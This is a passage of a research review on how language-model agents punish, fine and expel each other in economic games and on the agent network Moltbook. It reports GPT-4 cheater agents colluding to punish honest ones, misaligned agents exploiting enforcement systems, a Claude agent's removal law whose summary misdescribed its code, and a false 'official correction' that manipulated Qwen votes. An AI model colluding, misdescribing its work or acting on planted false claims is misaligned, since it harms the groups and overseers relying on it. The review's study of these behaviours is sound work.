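Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that competitive players may punish to get ahead of others, since each punishment point takes three times as much from its target as it costs the punisher. Low contributors may also resent people whose generosity makes them look bad. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging.

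### Qwen models in the same game

Po Han Teo, an independent researcher, reran this game with language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

To measure how well agents aimed their punishment, Teo calculated a targeting slope, the extra punishment an agent received for each extra token it had contributed. A negative slope means free riders received more punishment, and a positive slope means contributors did. The contributions in the table are averages for the final round.

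| Parameters | Without punishment (of 20) | With punishment | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Contributions were lower with punishment at every size. Teo contrasts this with the students in St. Gallen, whose final-round contributions rose from about 3 tokens to 15 when they could punish. The contrast with students in Athens or Muscat would have been less striking, since punishment did not raise their contributions either.

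Contributors received more punishment than free riders at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. If Teo measured punishment in points, each extra token contributed at 1.5 billion drew 0.62 more points of punishment, which took 1.9 tokens from the contributor on top of the usual loss of 0.6. The 32-billion model punished free riders more than contributors. There, each extra token contributed reduced punishment by a quarter of a point, which saved the contributor 0.75 tokens, slightly more than the 0.6 lost by contributing. Contributing was therefore slightly more profitable than free riding, but contributions did not rise.

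So punishing the wrong agents can't be the only reason punishment failed. Punishment also works only if its targets change their behaviour in response, and these models may not have done so. In Teo's games without punishment, the agents' contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, while people's contributions fell steadily. Teo takes this as evidence that the agents choose a contribution level at the start and don't revise it as they learn about the others.

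The agents did not seem to be taking revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, agents also targeted contributors in the first round, before anyone could have a grievance. Teo concludes that agents of this kind punish the most conspicuous contributor by reflex. That conclusion does not fit the 7-billion-parameter model, which targeted low contributors in the first round and high contributors overall.

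The design may also explain the lack of revenge. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists what each member put in the pot that round and states the price of a point. It does not mention earlier rounds, so an agent that saw only this text could not know that anyone had punished it. The prompt also does not explain that tokens in the pot benefit everyone. A small model might simply write larger numbers next to larger contributions, without judging anyone's conduct. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, whose punishment tokens have the same price and effect, repeated the rules at this stage and showed agents their own past actions and results.

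Small models can apparently recognise low contributors in other settings. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had agents rate their group members after every round of a public goods game. Across four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, agents that gave less than the rest of their group received worse ratings.

Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the cost of the sanction rather than its name, because the harshest of the four names, "punishment", did not discourage agents. Contributions were highest under that name at three of the four sizes tested.

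However, the sanction's name made a large difference, though not in the expected direction. The 14-billion model contributed 10.7 tokens when the sanction was called "punishment" and 5.9 when it was called "points", a gap twice the largest fall in the table. When it was called a "fee", the 7-billion model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without any sanction. The figures in the table match those for the "deduction" wording and would have been different under another name.

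Teo cautions that the targeting slope needs replication because it changed direction between sizes and varied considerably between wordings. Teo also notes that agents answered in free text and the program recorded zero punishment when it could not find a number in a reply, so the true amounts may be higher. Teo expects this to have little effect on the slopes and correlations, but that holds only if unreadable replies were about equally common at every level of contribution by the others.

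These findings come from one researcher's draft on a single family of models, which is now two years old. The draft is reasonable evidence that an agent can punish contributors without wanting revenge, but a poor guide to how often current models would do so. Bin Tareaf's results for small open models give some independent support to the finding that punishment did not help.

### A norm about punishing

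A group can also punish its second-order free riders, the members who leave the punishing to others. The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled this with two games in 1986. Sobkowicz (2003) describes and criticises both in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*.

In Axelrod's norms game, 20 simulated players repeatedly get the chance to cheat. A cheater gains something, and everyone else loses a little. The others can then punish the cheater, at some loss to themselves. Each player has a boldness, which determines how readily it cheats, and a vengefulness, which is the chance that it punishes a cheater. The players that do best become more common in the next generation, and small random changes produce new combinations of the two traits.

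Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations. At first boldness fell, because vengeful players lowered cheaters' scores by punishing them. Then vengefulness fell too, because punishing also lowers the punisher's score and brings no direct benefit. In two of the five runs cheating returned, and by the end almost everyone cheated and almost nobody punished.

Axelrod then added a rule that players could also punish anyone who had let a cheater go unpunished. He called this a metanorm, meaning a norm about how people respond when someone breaks another norm. With this rule, every run ended with high vengefulness and very little cheating.

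Sobkowicz points out that Axelrod had built part of this result into the model. Each player was equally likely to punish a non-punisher and a cheater, so no player could do one and neglect the other. When Sobkowicz let the two tendencies vary separately in a large population where everyone could see everyone else, players stopped punishing non-punishers because nobody punished them for stopping. The metanorm had only shifted the free-rider problem from punishing cheaters to punishing non-punishers.

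Even so, ordinary punishment survived in that population if the penalty for not punishing was larger than the cost of punishing. An occasional player that still punished non-punishers could reach everyone, which was enough to keep the others in line. Enforcement was less reliable when players could see only a few neighbours. In Sobkowicz's version only the first player to notice a cheater punishes it. If a cheater has *N* neighbours who each punish with probability *v*, and the penalty is *P*, it can expect to lose

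*P* × (1 − (1 − *v*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

With *v* at 0.1, a cheater with 20 neighbours can expect to lose 88% of the full penalty, but one with five neighbours can expect to lose only 41%. Members of a small group therefore need to be more vengeful than members of a large one to deter the same offence.

### Cheaters who punished the punishers

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) turned Axelrod's game into an exam followed by a discussion. Seven agents using a January 2024 version of GPT-4 could each take the exam honestly for about 50 points or cheat for about 80. The program then announced the scores and who had cheated. In the discussion, an agent could end its turn by naming the next speaker or by giving up 20 points to take 90 from another agent.

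Horiguchi and colleagues prompted each agent with scores out of 7 for boldness and vengefulness. They formed groups with high or low values of each trait and ran each kind of group ten times. Agents punished most when both traits were high, which is unsurprising, since bold agents commit the offences that vengeful agents punish.

The ten runs with high values of both traits varied greatly. In two of them, an honest agent punished a cheater, and another cheater then punished the honest agent. The agents' explanations show that they were protecting others that used the same strategy, in order to increase their own scores. In two other runs, almost everyone cheated, and others punished the agents that punished cheating because they thought those agents were disrupting order. In two more runs, nobody punished anyone.

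Horiguchi and colleagues conclude that a metanorm emerged from the discussions. Their abstract describes it as a norm of punishing those who fail to punish cheating, but in the cases they report, the agents punished those who had punished cheating. This protects cheaters and so undermines the rule against cheating that Axelrod's metanorm supports.

Four runs are also probably too few to show that any norm exists. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot show this, because agents may act alike out of imitation or self-interest. A norm also requires shared expectations about what others do and what they ought to do. Agents that protect fellow cheaters to raise their own scores could simply be allies. The researchers had also told these agents that they were highly vengeful, so the prompt may have caused some of the retaliation.

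Muralidharan and colleagues measured such expectations by asking agents privately after each round. Agents agreed more closely about what others typically contributed than about what they ought to contribute. The questions also raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, depending on the model, so asking about a norm can strengthen the behaviour that the norm is supposed to explain.

In another experiment, Horiguchi and colleagues let boldness and vengefulness evolve. After each round of exam and discussion, the program copied the two highest scorers, kept the middle three agents and dropped the two lowest. Over 40 rounds, the averages circled around the middle of both scales, while punishment rose and then settled. The researchers then replaced the numbers with personality descriptions of about ten words, which the model rephrased from one generation to the next. In two of five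 runs, cheaters quickly disappeared, but in another, cheating was common. The outcome depended on the group's initial personalities.

### Moralists at a shared meal

A model can apply Axelrod's kind of metanorm if its instructions describe one. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya and colleagues had eight agents using Llama 3 70B, a chat model from 2024, eat out in two groups of four. Each group split the bill equally. An agent could order a budget meal, or a premium meal that it preferred but that the others would help pay for. The researchers took four strategies from a mathematical model that Boyd and Richerson published in 1992, and assigned one to each agent:

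- A moralist orders the budget meal. It punishes agents that order the premium meal, agents that fail to punish them, and agents that fail to punish non-punishers.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes only those who order the premium one.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the premium meal until someone punishes it, and the budget meal from then on.

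The agents' orders matched their strategies every time, and their accuracy in punishing extended to non-punishers.

After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of another randomly chosen agent. If the other agent was ahead by *d* points, the first agent copied its strategy with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>). The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when the other agent is 3 points ahead, so a difference of a few points can determine which strategy spreads.

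Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixes of agents with three penalty settings, and ran each combination once for ten meals. Both mixes had two cooperator-punishers and one easy-going cooperator.

| Penalty setting | Start: 3 moralists, 2 reluctant cooperators | Start: 2 moralists, 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators take over | Reluctant cooperators take over |
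| Target loses 3, punisher loses 1 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| Target loses 6, punisher loses 1 | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

When Warnakulasuriya and colleagues let the model choose the penalties, the agents that started out defecting won in both mixes, and in the first mix they had taken over by the second meal. When the researchers stated penalties of 3 or 6, these agents disappeared. The researchers suggest that the model chose penalties too small to make defection unprofitable, but they do not report the amounts.

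The experiment had only six runs, and the copying was partly random. Moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same once nobody defects, so which of them ends up ahead depends on chance. The number of reluctant cooperators is also an imperfect measure of defection, because these agents order the budget meal after their first punishment.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues think the results suggest that language-model agents can reproduce Boyd and Richerson's mathematical predictions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers assigned the strategies and used a formula to determine who copied whom. The size of the penalty was one of the few things they left to the model. They did so in two runs, and cooperation broke down in both.

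### The wrong target, the wrong amount or the wrong norm

Punishment can harm a group when it falls on the wrong agents, is too weak or too severe, or enforces a bad rule. These faults need different remedies, so correcting one may not correct the others.

Punishing the wrong agents may be the easiest problem to correct, at least in simple games. Llama 3 chose its targets well when its instructions defined them, while Qwen 2.5, which chose poorly, had a prompt that did not explain what the pot was for. In competitive settings, though, agents may also misdirect punishment because they gain from it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems to get ahead of their competitors, without being trained or prompted to do so.

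Punishing a free rider can hurt the group if the punishment is too large. In the game that Herrmann and colleagues used, suppose Carl keeps all 20 of his tokens while the other three players contribute everything. He ends up with 12 more tokens than if he had contributed. Five punishment points take 15 tokens from him, which is enough to make free riding unprofitable, and cost the group 20 tokens in total. If he then contributes everything, the group is 12 tokens better off each round and recovers the loss in two rounds. If the other three each give him the maximum of ten points, the group loses 120 tokens, and Carl would have to contribute everything for ten rounds, the length of the whole game, to make up for it.

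Language models seem to punish too little in some cases and too much in others. Llama 3's penalties were probably too small, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's donors may have punished too heavily in Vallinder and Hughes's game.

Some newer models overestimate how much people punish. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 450 everyday situations in which someone breaks a social norm, and asked how onlookers would respond and how they should. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers compared the answers with those of 871 people in the United States.

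People's answers depended heavily on how well the onlooker knew the offender. People expected friends and relatives to do nothing in 22% of cases, acquaintances in 38% and strangers in 60%. The models predicted gossip, confrontation and other sanctions in many cases where people expected no reaction, and they matched people's answers least well when the onlooker was a stranger. When asked what onlookers should do rather than what they would do, the models favoured gossip less and open confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint.

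The models differed in harshness. The open models overestimated gossip most, by up to 66 percentage points for acquaintances, while Claude rated the offences as less wrong than people did. The experiment tested predictions about other people, so it does not show that the models would punish more themselves. But an agent that expects others to punish harshly could well see its own harshness as normal, and it may also give too little weight to a group's decision not to punish.

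A bad rule is the hardest fault to notice, because enforcement can look as it should. Boyd and Richerson called their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. A moralist punishes anyone who breaks the rule and anyone who lets an offender go, and this works the same way whatever the rule is. Suppose three moralists at the shared meal believed that everyone should order the premium meal, and each took 3 points from anyone who did not. A fourth diner who ordered the budget meal would lose 9 points and soon learn to order the premium one, although all four would be better off with budget meals. Punishing more accurately or more heavily would only make this rule harder to escape.

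Whether a rule is harmful also depends on whose losses are counted. In Axelrod's norms game, each act of cheating hurts all the other players, but Horiguchi and colleagues list no such loss in their payoffs. If all seven agents cheat and nobody punishes, each gets about 80 points instead of 50, while every punishment lowers the group's total by 110. So in points, the agents that defended cheating were right that punishing it made the group worse off. The game did not include the people a dishonest exam would harm, such as employers who rely on the results.

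Most experiments with language models cannot show whether agents would also enforce a harmful rule, because the conduct that counts as good in them also earns the group more. Agents that reliably enforce contributions in a public goods game may do so because they understand that contributions help the group, or because they enforce whatever standard seems to apply. Researchers could test this by putting the same agents in a group whose established rule lowers everyone's earnings and seeing whether they punish the first member who breaks it.

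## Fines and expulsion in commons games

In most of the games so far, the experimenters decided what counted as good conduct, and agents chose only whether and how to enforce it. In two commons games, the agents also vote on the rule itself. In the first, the rule is written as a sentence, and agents pay individually to punish those who break it. In the second, the rule is a short computer program that can fine agents or remove them from the group, and no single agent has to pay for enforcement.

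### A lake that agents have to figure out

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a fishing game in which agents have to work out the payoffs for themselves, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a memorised strategy. Each villager is told only that it must eat a fixed amount of fish each day and dies if its payoff falls below zero. It can see how hard other villagers fish and how well off they are, but not how effort turns into fish or how fast the lake refills.

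Each round has four steps.

1. Each villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Its catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish in the lake.
2. It may pay to reduce another villager's payoff.
3. It observes how others have done and may imitate the successful ones.
4. Each villager proposes a policy for the community. They vote, and the winning proposal applies in the next round.

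If *R* fish remain after the harvest, the lake gains *r* × *R* × (1 − *R*/300) fish before the next round. The growth rate *r* is 0.2 in a poor lake and 0.6 in a rich one. The gain is largest when the lake is half full, at 15 fish a round in the poor lake and 45 in the rich one. Ten villagers can therefore each take at most 1.5 fish a round from the poor lake, or 4.5 from the rich one, without depleting it. A run ends when the fish are nearly gone or when the first villager starves, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

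### What happens when punishment stops

Gupta and colleagues first ran the game with programs that follow fixed rules. These villagers' shared policy is the median of the catch limits they propose. Each villager sometimes inspects another at random and may punish it if it has caught more than the limit. Villagers also tend to copy the strategies of those who are better off.

In some of these runs, Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment at round 15, and cooperation then fell rapidly. They originally called punishment a key mechanism for sustaining cooperation. In the version they presented at a 2026 conference, they call it a useful one and say that cooperation collapses faster without it. Larger penalties generally helped groups last longer when the lake refilled at a moderate rate.

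The list of settings for these runs gives the cost of punishing as zero. If that is right, the problem of second-order free riders did not arise. In that case, the runs show what punishment does, but not whether agents would punish if doing so reduced their own payoffs.

The researchers also compared altruistic villagers, which fish less, with selfish ones. Altruistic groups lasted longest in the poor lake. In the rich lake, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, in which some villagers caught too little and starved. It is unclear how much punishment contributed to these results, because Gupta and colleagues describe the altruists as punishing more, but their list of settings gives altruists at most a 10% chance of punishing a violation and selfish villagers a 40% to 50% chance.

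### Seven language models in the same game

In the language-model version, agents read about other villagers' efforts and payoffs and decide whether to imitate them, instead of copying successful villagers by formula. There is also no formula for detecting violations. To punish, an agent replies with one villager's number. Each agent starts with either an altruistic strategy, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

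Gupta and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 in groups that were entirely selfish, half altruistic or entirely altruistic. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 50 rounds. They published most of the survival times as charts.

| Model | Poor lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasts longer with altruists | Often reaches 50 rounds, especially from a selfish start |
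| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | Last longer with altruists | Last about 30 rounds with any mix |
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 32B | Collapse early with any mix | Often last longer from a selfish start; altruists sometimes starve |

In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 lasted clearly longer than every other model. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival there, and the share of altruists for 2%. In the poor lake, the model accounted for 6% and the share of altruists for 2%. Another 11% arose because altruism helped some models and not others. Most of the variation was between runs with the same model and the same share of altruists, so ten runs give only a rough idea of how long a particular group will last.

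The policies that agents adopted help explain DeepSeek-R1's success. In one pair of examples from the rich lake, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began with a policy that everyone should fish with full effort, on the assumption that this was sustainable. Enforcing this policy would have meant punishing villagers who fished less. DeepSeek-R1's group had lowered the recommended effort to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's group did not do so until round 30.

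Gupta and colleagues write that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation across different language models. But they do not report how often any model punished or whom it chose, and they ran no language-model groups without punishment. The finding of a collapse after round 15 applies only to the simple programs. Punishment may have shortened some of the language models' runs. If the language models faced the same penalty of 10 as the simple programs, one punishment would have taken from a villager more than six rounds of sustainable catch in the poor lake, and a run ends when the first villager starves.

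The researchers removed the shared policy and the chance to learn from successful peers in tests with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. The figure for groups with both is calculated from their other averages.

| What agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Learning from peers only | 17.6 |
| Both | about 23 |
| Shared policy only | 27.1 |

Agents that could learn from their peers but had no shared policy could presumably still punish each other, yet their groups lasted little longer than groups with neither peer learning nor a policy. The option to punish apparently does little good when agents have not agreed on what to punish. Learning from peers may do harm when a policy exists, because the agents who look most successful early on are often overfishing. GPT-4o was an exception. Its groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with a policy alone, compared with 32.3 for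 the other two models.

A written policy may also have no effect. By round 40, the DeepSeek-R1 group's policy required villagers to pay part of their earnings into a common pool, but the game had no such pool. By round 50, the policy called for penalties for anyone outside a narrow range of effort, but individual villagers still chose whether to pay for them.

### Laws that run as programs

Gregory Rehm, a researcher at Meta, had agents write their rules as working code in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, published in September 2026. In his game, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 fish a round. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good.

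After each harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose one law as a short Python program. The game tests the law on a copy of the current state and returns it for correction if it breaks the basic rules, for example by creating fish from nothing. The other agents then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". If a majority votes for it, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

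Laws can limit catches, tax agents, share out a common treasury or remove members. A catch limit comes with a fine. If the limit is 7 and Carl takes 12, the game takes back the extra 5 unless the agents have voted for a lower rate. The fine cannot exceed the excess, so Carl is no worse off than if he had obeyed. The game detects every violation; if it missed many, such a fine would be a weak deterrent. The other agents give up nothing to punish him, so there is no second-order free riding once a law has passed. Rehm did not test fines separately from catch limits, so their effect on overfishing is unknown.

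He tested eight models in three lakes, running each combination five times. In the table, a group survives if it completes all 12 rounds without anyone starving, even if it has voted some members out.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Groups surviving without laws | Groups surviving with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Strained | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
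| Too small | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Self-government seems to help when the lake can feed everyone, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It made almost no difference to survival in the other two lakes. In the smallest lake, a group without savings has to lose a member, because a sustainable catch of 28 feeds only four.

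### Drafting removals and voting them down

Agents often proposed removing members but rarely passed those laws. Across the three lakes, they drafted 2,171 valid laws and passed 531. The two most common types were catch limits, which passed 35% of the time, and welfare payments, which passed 23% of the time. Laws that would immediately remove someone were the third most common type, but only 1.6% of them passed. Including laws that might remove someone later, agents drafted 464 removal laws and passed 13.

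The next table gives the results by model. The last two columns come from a version of the smallest lake in which the models could reason at length before proposing and voting.

| Model | Survived abundant lake, without and with laws (of 5) | Removal laws passed, all lakes | Removal laws passed, smallest lake with reasoning | Survived smallest lake with reasoning (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0, 4 | 0 of 37 | 1 of 15 | 1 |
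| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3, 5 | 3 of 126 | 3 of 57 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5, 5 | None drafted | 5 of 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4, 5 | None drafted | 29 of 39 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3, 5 | 2 of 87 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3, 5 | 2 of 148 | 2 of 7 | 2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3, 1 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0, 0 | 3 of 62 | 2 of 26 | 0 |

Reasoning affected the two GPT-5.4 models most, as they had drafted no removal laws without it. Overall, it raised the number of groups that survived the smallest lake from 1 to 11 out of 40, and all 11 had reduced their membership. Passing removal laws did not guarantee survival, though. When Rehm let a single agent enact laws without a vote, every removal law took effect, but only 6 of 40 groups survived.

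Self-interest explains part of the resistance. Agents nearly always wrote removal laws in general terms, such as a limit on the number of members, and learned whom a law would remove only when the game tested it. Qwen 3.5 122B then voted for its own law 85% of the time if the law removed another agent, and 3% of the time if the law removed Qwen. Seven of the eight models voted for their own laws more often when the laws removed another agent.

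Agents usually voted against a law even when it would have spared them. In the smallest lake, agents without extended reasoning voted for such laws only 18% of the time, compared with 6% for laws that would have removed them. The spared agents may have had good reason, because many of these laws would have removed more agents than the long-run shortage required. Of the 118 laws that named someone, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once, although a full lake could feed four. Some groups had already depleted their lake too far to feed four, but that is unlikely to explain all 91.

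Only one of those 91 laws passed. The law, written by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, removed four of the five members, including its author. Three of the four removed agents voted for it, and the remaining agent survived to the end. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Since all five had started together, the code seems to have kept whoever came first in the program's list. The voters saw only a summary and the names, so they could not have noticed the difference.

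### Breaking a rule or being one too many

A group may expel a member for breaking a rule or because it cannot feed everyone. The threat of expulsion for breaking a rule may deter overfishing, since members can stay by following the rule. If the group expels members because food is short, good behaviour does not protect them, so expulsion deters nothing and only reduces the number of agents that need fish. Rehm's experiment mainly tests expulsion due to food shortage, so its results provide little evidence about whether agents would expel a free rider.

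The laws that Rehm prints fit this reading. They remove agents based on how long they have been members, where they appear in a list, or whether they can catch enough to live on. Rehm took one such law from a Mistral Small 4 run and put it to all eight models in a separate test. The agent it removed there had caught 5 fish in the last round and the others had caught 7 each, so a punishment for overfishing would have removed any of the others before it.

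Another version of the game gave the smallest lake's community a treasury of 100 fish. The lake supplies 7 fish a round fewer than the group needs, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for the whole game if agents passed a law to share it out. Eleven of 40 groups survived, ten of them with all five members. Agents drafted 49 removal laws, down from 147, although the groups overfished in 57% of rounds, about as often as before. If agents had drafted these laws mainly to punish overfishing, the treasury should have made less difference.

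However, agents also drafted 117 removal laws in the abundant lake, where nobody had to leave. Some of these may have been aimed at agents that took too much. Rehm sorted laws by what they did rather than why they were drafted, so there is no count of laws against rule-breakers.

Expulsion in GovSim-SelfGovern is permanent unless a later law brings the agent back, so it is a much heavier penalty than losing a tie in RepuNet or missing one round in Cross and colleagues' exclusion game. This may partly explain the agents' reluctance to vote for it.

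### Removals that come later

Agents were much more willing to pass a removal law that would not take effect immediately. In the test with the Mistral law, 8% of votes were in favour when the law removed a named agent immediately, compared with 55% when it applied only if the stock fell to 10 fish. Most voters mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most had not overlooked it.

Rehm concludes that how a choice is presented to agents matters more than their ethical beliefs. But the two laws also differ in substance, so a voter could reasonably accept the second and reject the first. The first is certain to remove someone, while the second removes someone only in an emergency that may never come. Agents passed 66 such delayed laws during the games, and only 24 were followed by a removal.

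A follow-up test separated the effect of the delay from the effect of naming the victim. When the delayed law named another agent, support fell only from 56% to 51%, but when it named the voter, it fell from 54% to 15%. Leaving out the name therefore mostly makes agents less likely to protect themselves, even though they could have worked out from the catches who was at risk.

### Evidence and a warning before removal

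Rehm also asked the models to vote on a simple law that removes one named agent. He kept the law the same but varied the state of the lake, whether the named agent was the voter or a peer, and a note at the start of the prompt. The models voted with both standard and extended reasoning, for a total of 5,760 votes. The table shows the percentage of votes in favour for five of the twelve versions of the note.

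| Note | Removing a peer | Removing oneself | Removing oneself, smallest lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 15.0 | 33.8 |
| Removal requires a violation, evidence and a warning | 22.5 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| Put the community first | 56.2 | 51.2 | 91.2 |
| Put your own survival first | 62.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The second note requires due process. An agent may be removed only after a documented violation, with public evidence and a warning in an earlier round. The note reduced support for removing a peer by 28 percentage points. Support fell in every model, with drops ranging from 7 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 57 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Telling voters that the removed agent would die reduced support by only 10 points.

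Procedure matters more than death, which Rehm finds surprising, but the two notes do different things. The due-process note makes removing the agent on the ballot illegitimate, because that agent had broken no rule and received no warning, while the other note only describes a consequence. A voter that followed the due-process note would have voted no every time, yet more than a fifth of the votes were in favour. The result shows that agents partly respect a stated procedure, but not that they would have demanded one if none had been stated, or that they would expel an agent that had overfished after a warning. Testing the last claim would require a ballot on an agent that had met all the conditions for expulsion, and Rehm included none.

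Extended reasoning seems to make the procedure more effective. In the smallest lake, it raised support for removal from 34 to 53 out of 70 votes without the due-process note. With the note, support fell from 30 to 18. The fall alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is much less likely to be.

Requiring proof of a violation protects innocent members, but it doesn't help when the lake cannot feed everyone and nobody has done anything wrong. The group then needs another way to choose whom to remove, such as a lottery or a call for volunteers. Volunteers might come forward, since 91% of agents accepted their own removal when a note told them to put the community first. But the note also praised sacrifice and promised that the community's survival would reward it, so Rehm treats the result as an upper limit on what wording can achieve.

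Votes of this kind are also open to manipulation. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to remove an agent from an abundant lake, where removal was pointless. The most effective message, written as an official correction, falsely claimed that the lake was too small and that the agent had agreed to leave and would receive support afterwards. Votes for removal rose from 3 to 37 out of 40. The message accused nobody of misconduct, so agents would need to check claims about the shared resource as carefully as claims about one another.

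## Criticism and accusation among agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People connect their own agents to it, and unlike the games, where researchers set the rules and payoffs, it has no scoring system that rewards agents for cooperating. Some agents still criticise each other, and two studies concluded from this that agents enforce norms. Neither study followed the criticised agents to see whether their behaviour changed.

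### What one agent can do to another

Moltbook works much like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in communities devoted to a topic, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, while people are meant only to watch. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by the time Meta bought it in March, but Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, counted only about 120,000 that had posted by 9 March.

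The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer. By default, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through it. It looks at the feed and may comment on a post or write one.

An agent that objects to another's conduct can reply, complain in a separate post or downvote the offender, but it cannot fine or expel anyone. Votes add up to a score called karma, and Moltbook ranks posts by score, so downvotes could make an offender less visible, a mild form of ostracism. But agents rarely downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, and one downvote for every 163 upvotes on posts. This may not reflect tolerance, since agents also mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist.

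Besides the agents, a bot belonging to Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, helps keep order on the site. Mediafax's *Moltbook*, which relays an NBC News story from the site's first days, quotes him as saying that the bot deletes spam and bans users.

### Warnings under risky posts

If a post tells agents to run a command, one of them might run it on its owner's computer, so a warning in the comments could prevent harm. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for such warnings in an archive of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments.

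The study gave each post a risk score by counting words that tell a reader to do something, such as "run", "use", "must" and "how to", and dividing by the post's length. It classified any post with a score above zero as "action-inducing", which covered 7,173 posts, or 18.4%. It also sorted the comments by keyword. Words such as "unsafe", "risky" and "against rules" marked a comment as norm-enforcing, and other lists identified endorsements and insults.

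Most comments were not endorsements, warnings or insults. Among those that were, endorsements were more common than warnings, and insults were rare. Warnings made up a larger share of the comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts. Manik and Wang call this difference significant and conclude that agents regulate each other selectively. However, they describe no statistical test and show the shares only in a chart, so the size of the difference is unclear.

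The keywords could also produce such a difference without any agent criticising another. "We should all read more poetry" counts as action-inducing because it contains "should". A post advising agents never to run unknown code also counts as action-inducing, and a reply that agrees with it ("Yes, very risky") counts as a warning against it. Posts about security probably contain more commands than other posts, and their replies probably contain more words like "unsafe", whether or not they agree with the post.

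The archive also has few replies, with one comment for every seven posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger collection has about five comments for every post, so Manik and Wang may have missed many warnings and other comments.

### Complaints about a flood of token posts

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a clearer offence. In February, agents flooded Moltbook with posts for mbc-20, a scheme for creating and trading tokens on the site. Each of these protocol posts contained a line of code in a fixed format, so a program could find them without interpreting them. They made up 57% of the million posts in the paper's collection, which covers the site's first month, and 96% of all posts on 9 February.

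The researchers searched 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency for posts discussing the scheme in ordinary language. They found 886 and classed 305 as complaints, ranging from open objections to grumbles such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the code). The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

| | Invaded by protocol posts | Not invaded |
|---|---|---|
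| Communities | 47 | 113 |
| Discussed the scheme | 30 | 60 |
| Complained at least once | 21 | 30 |
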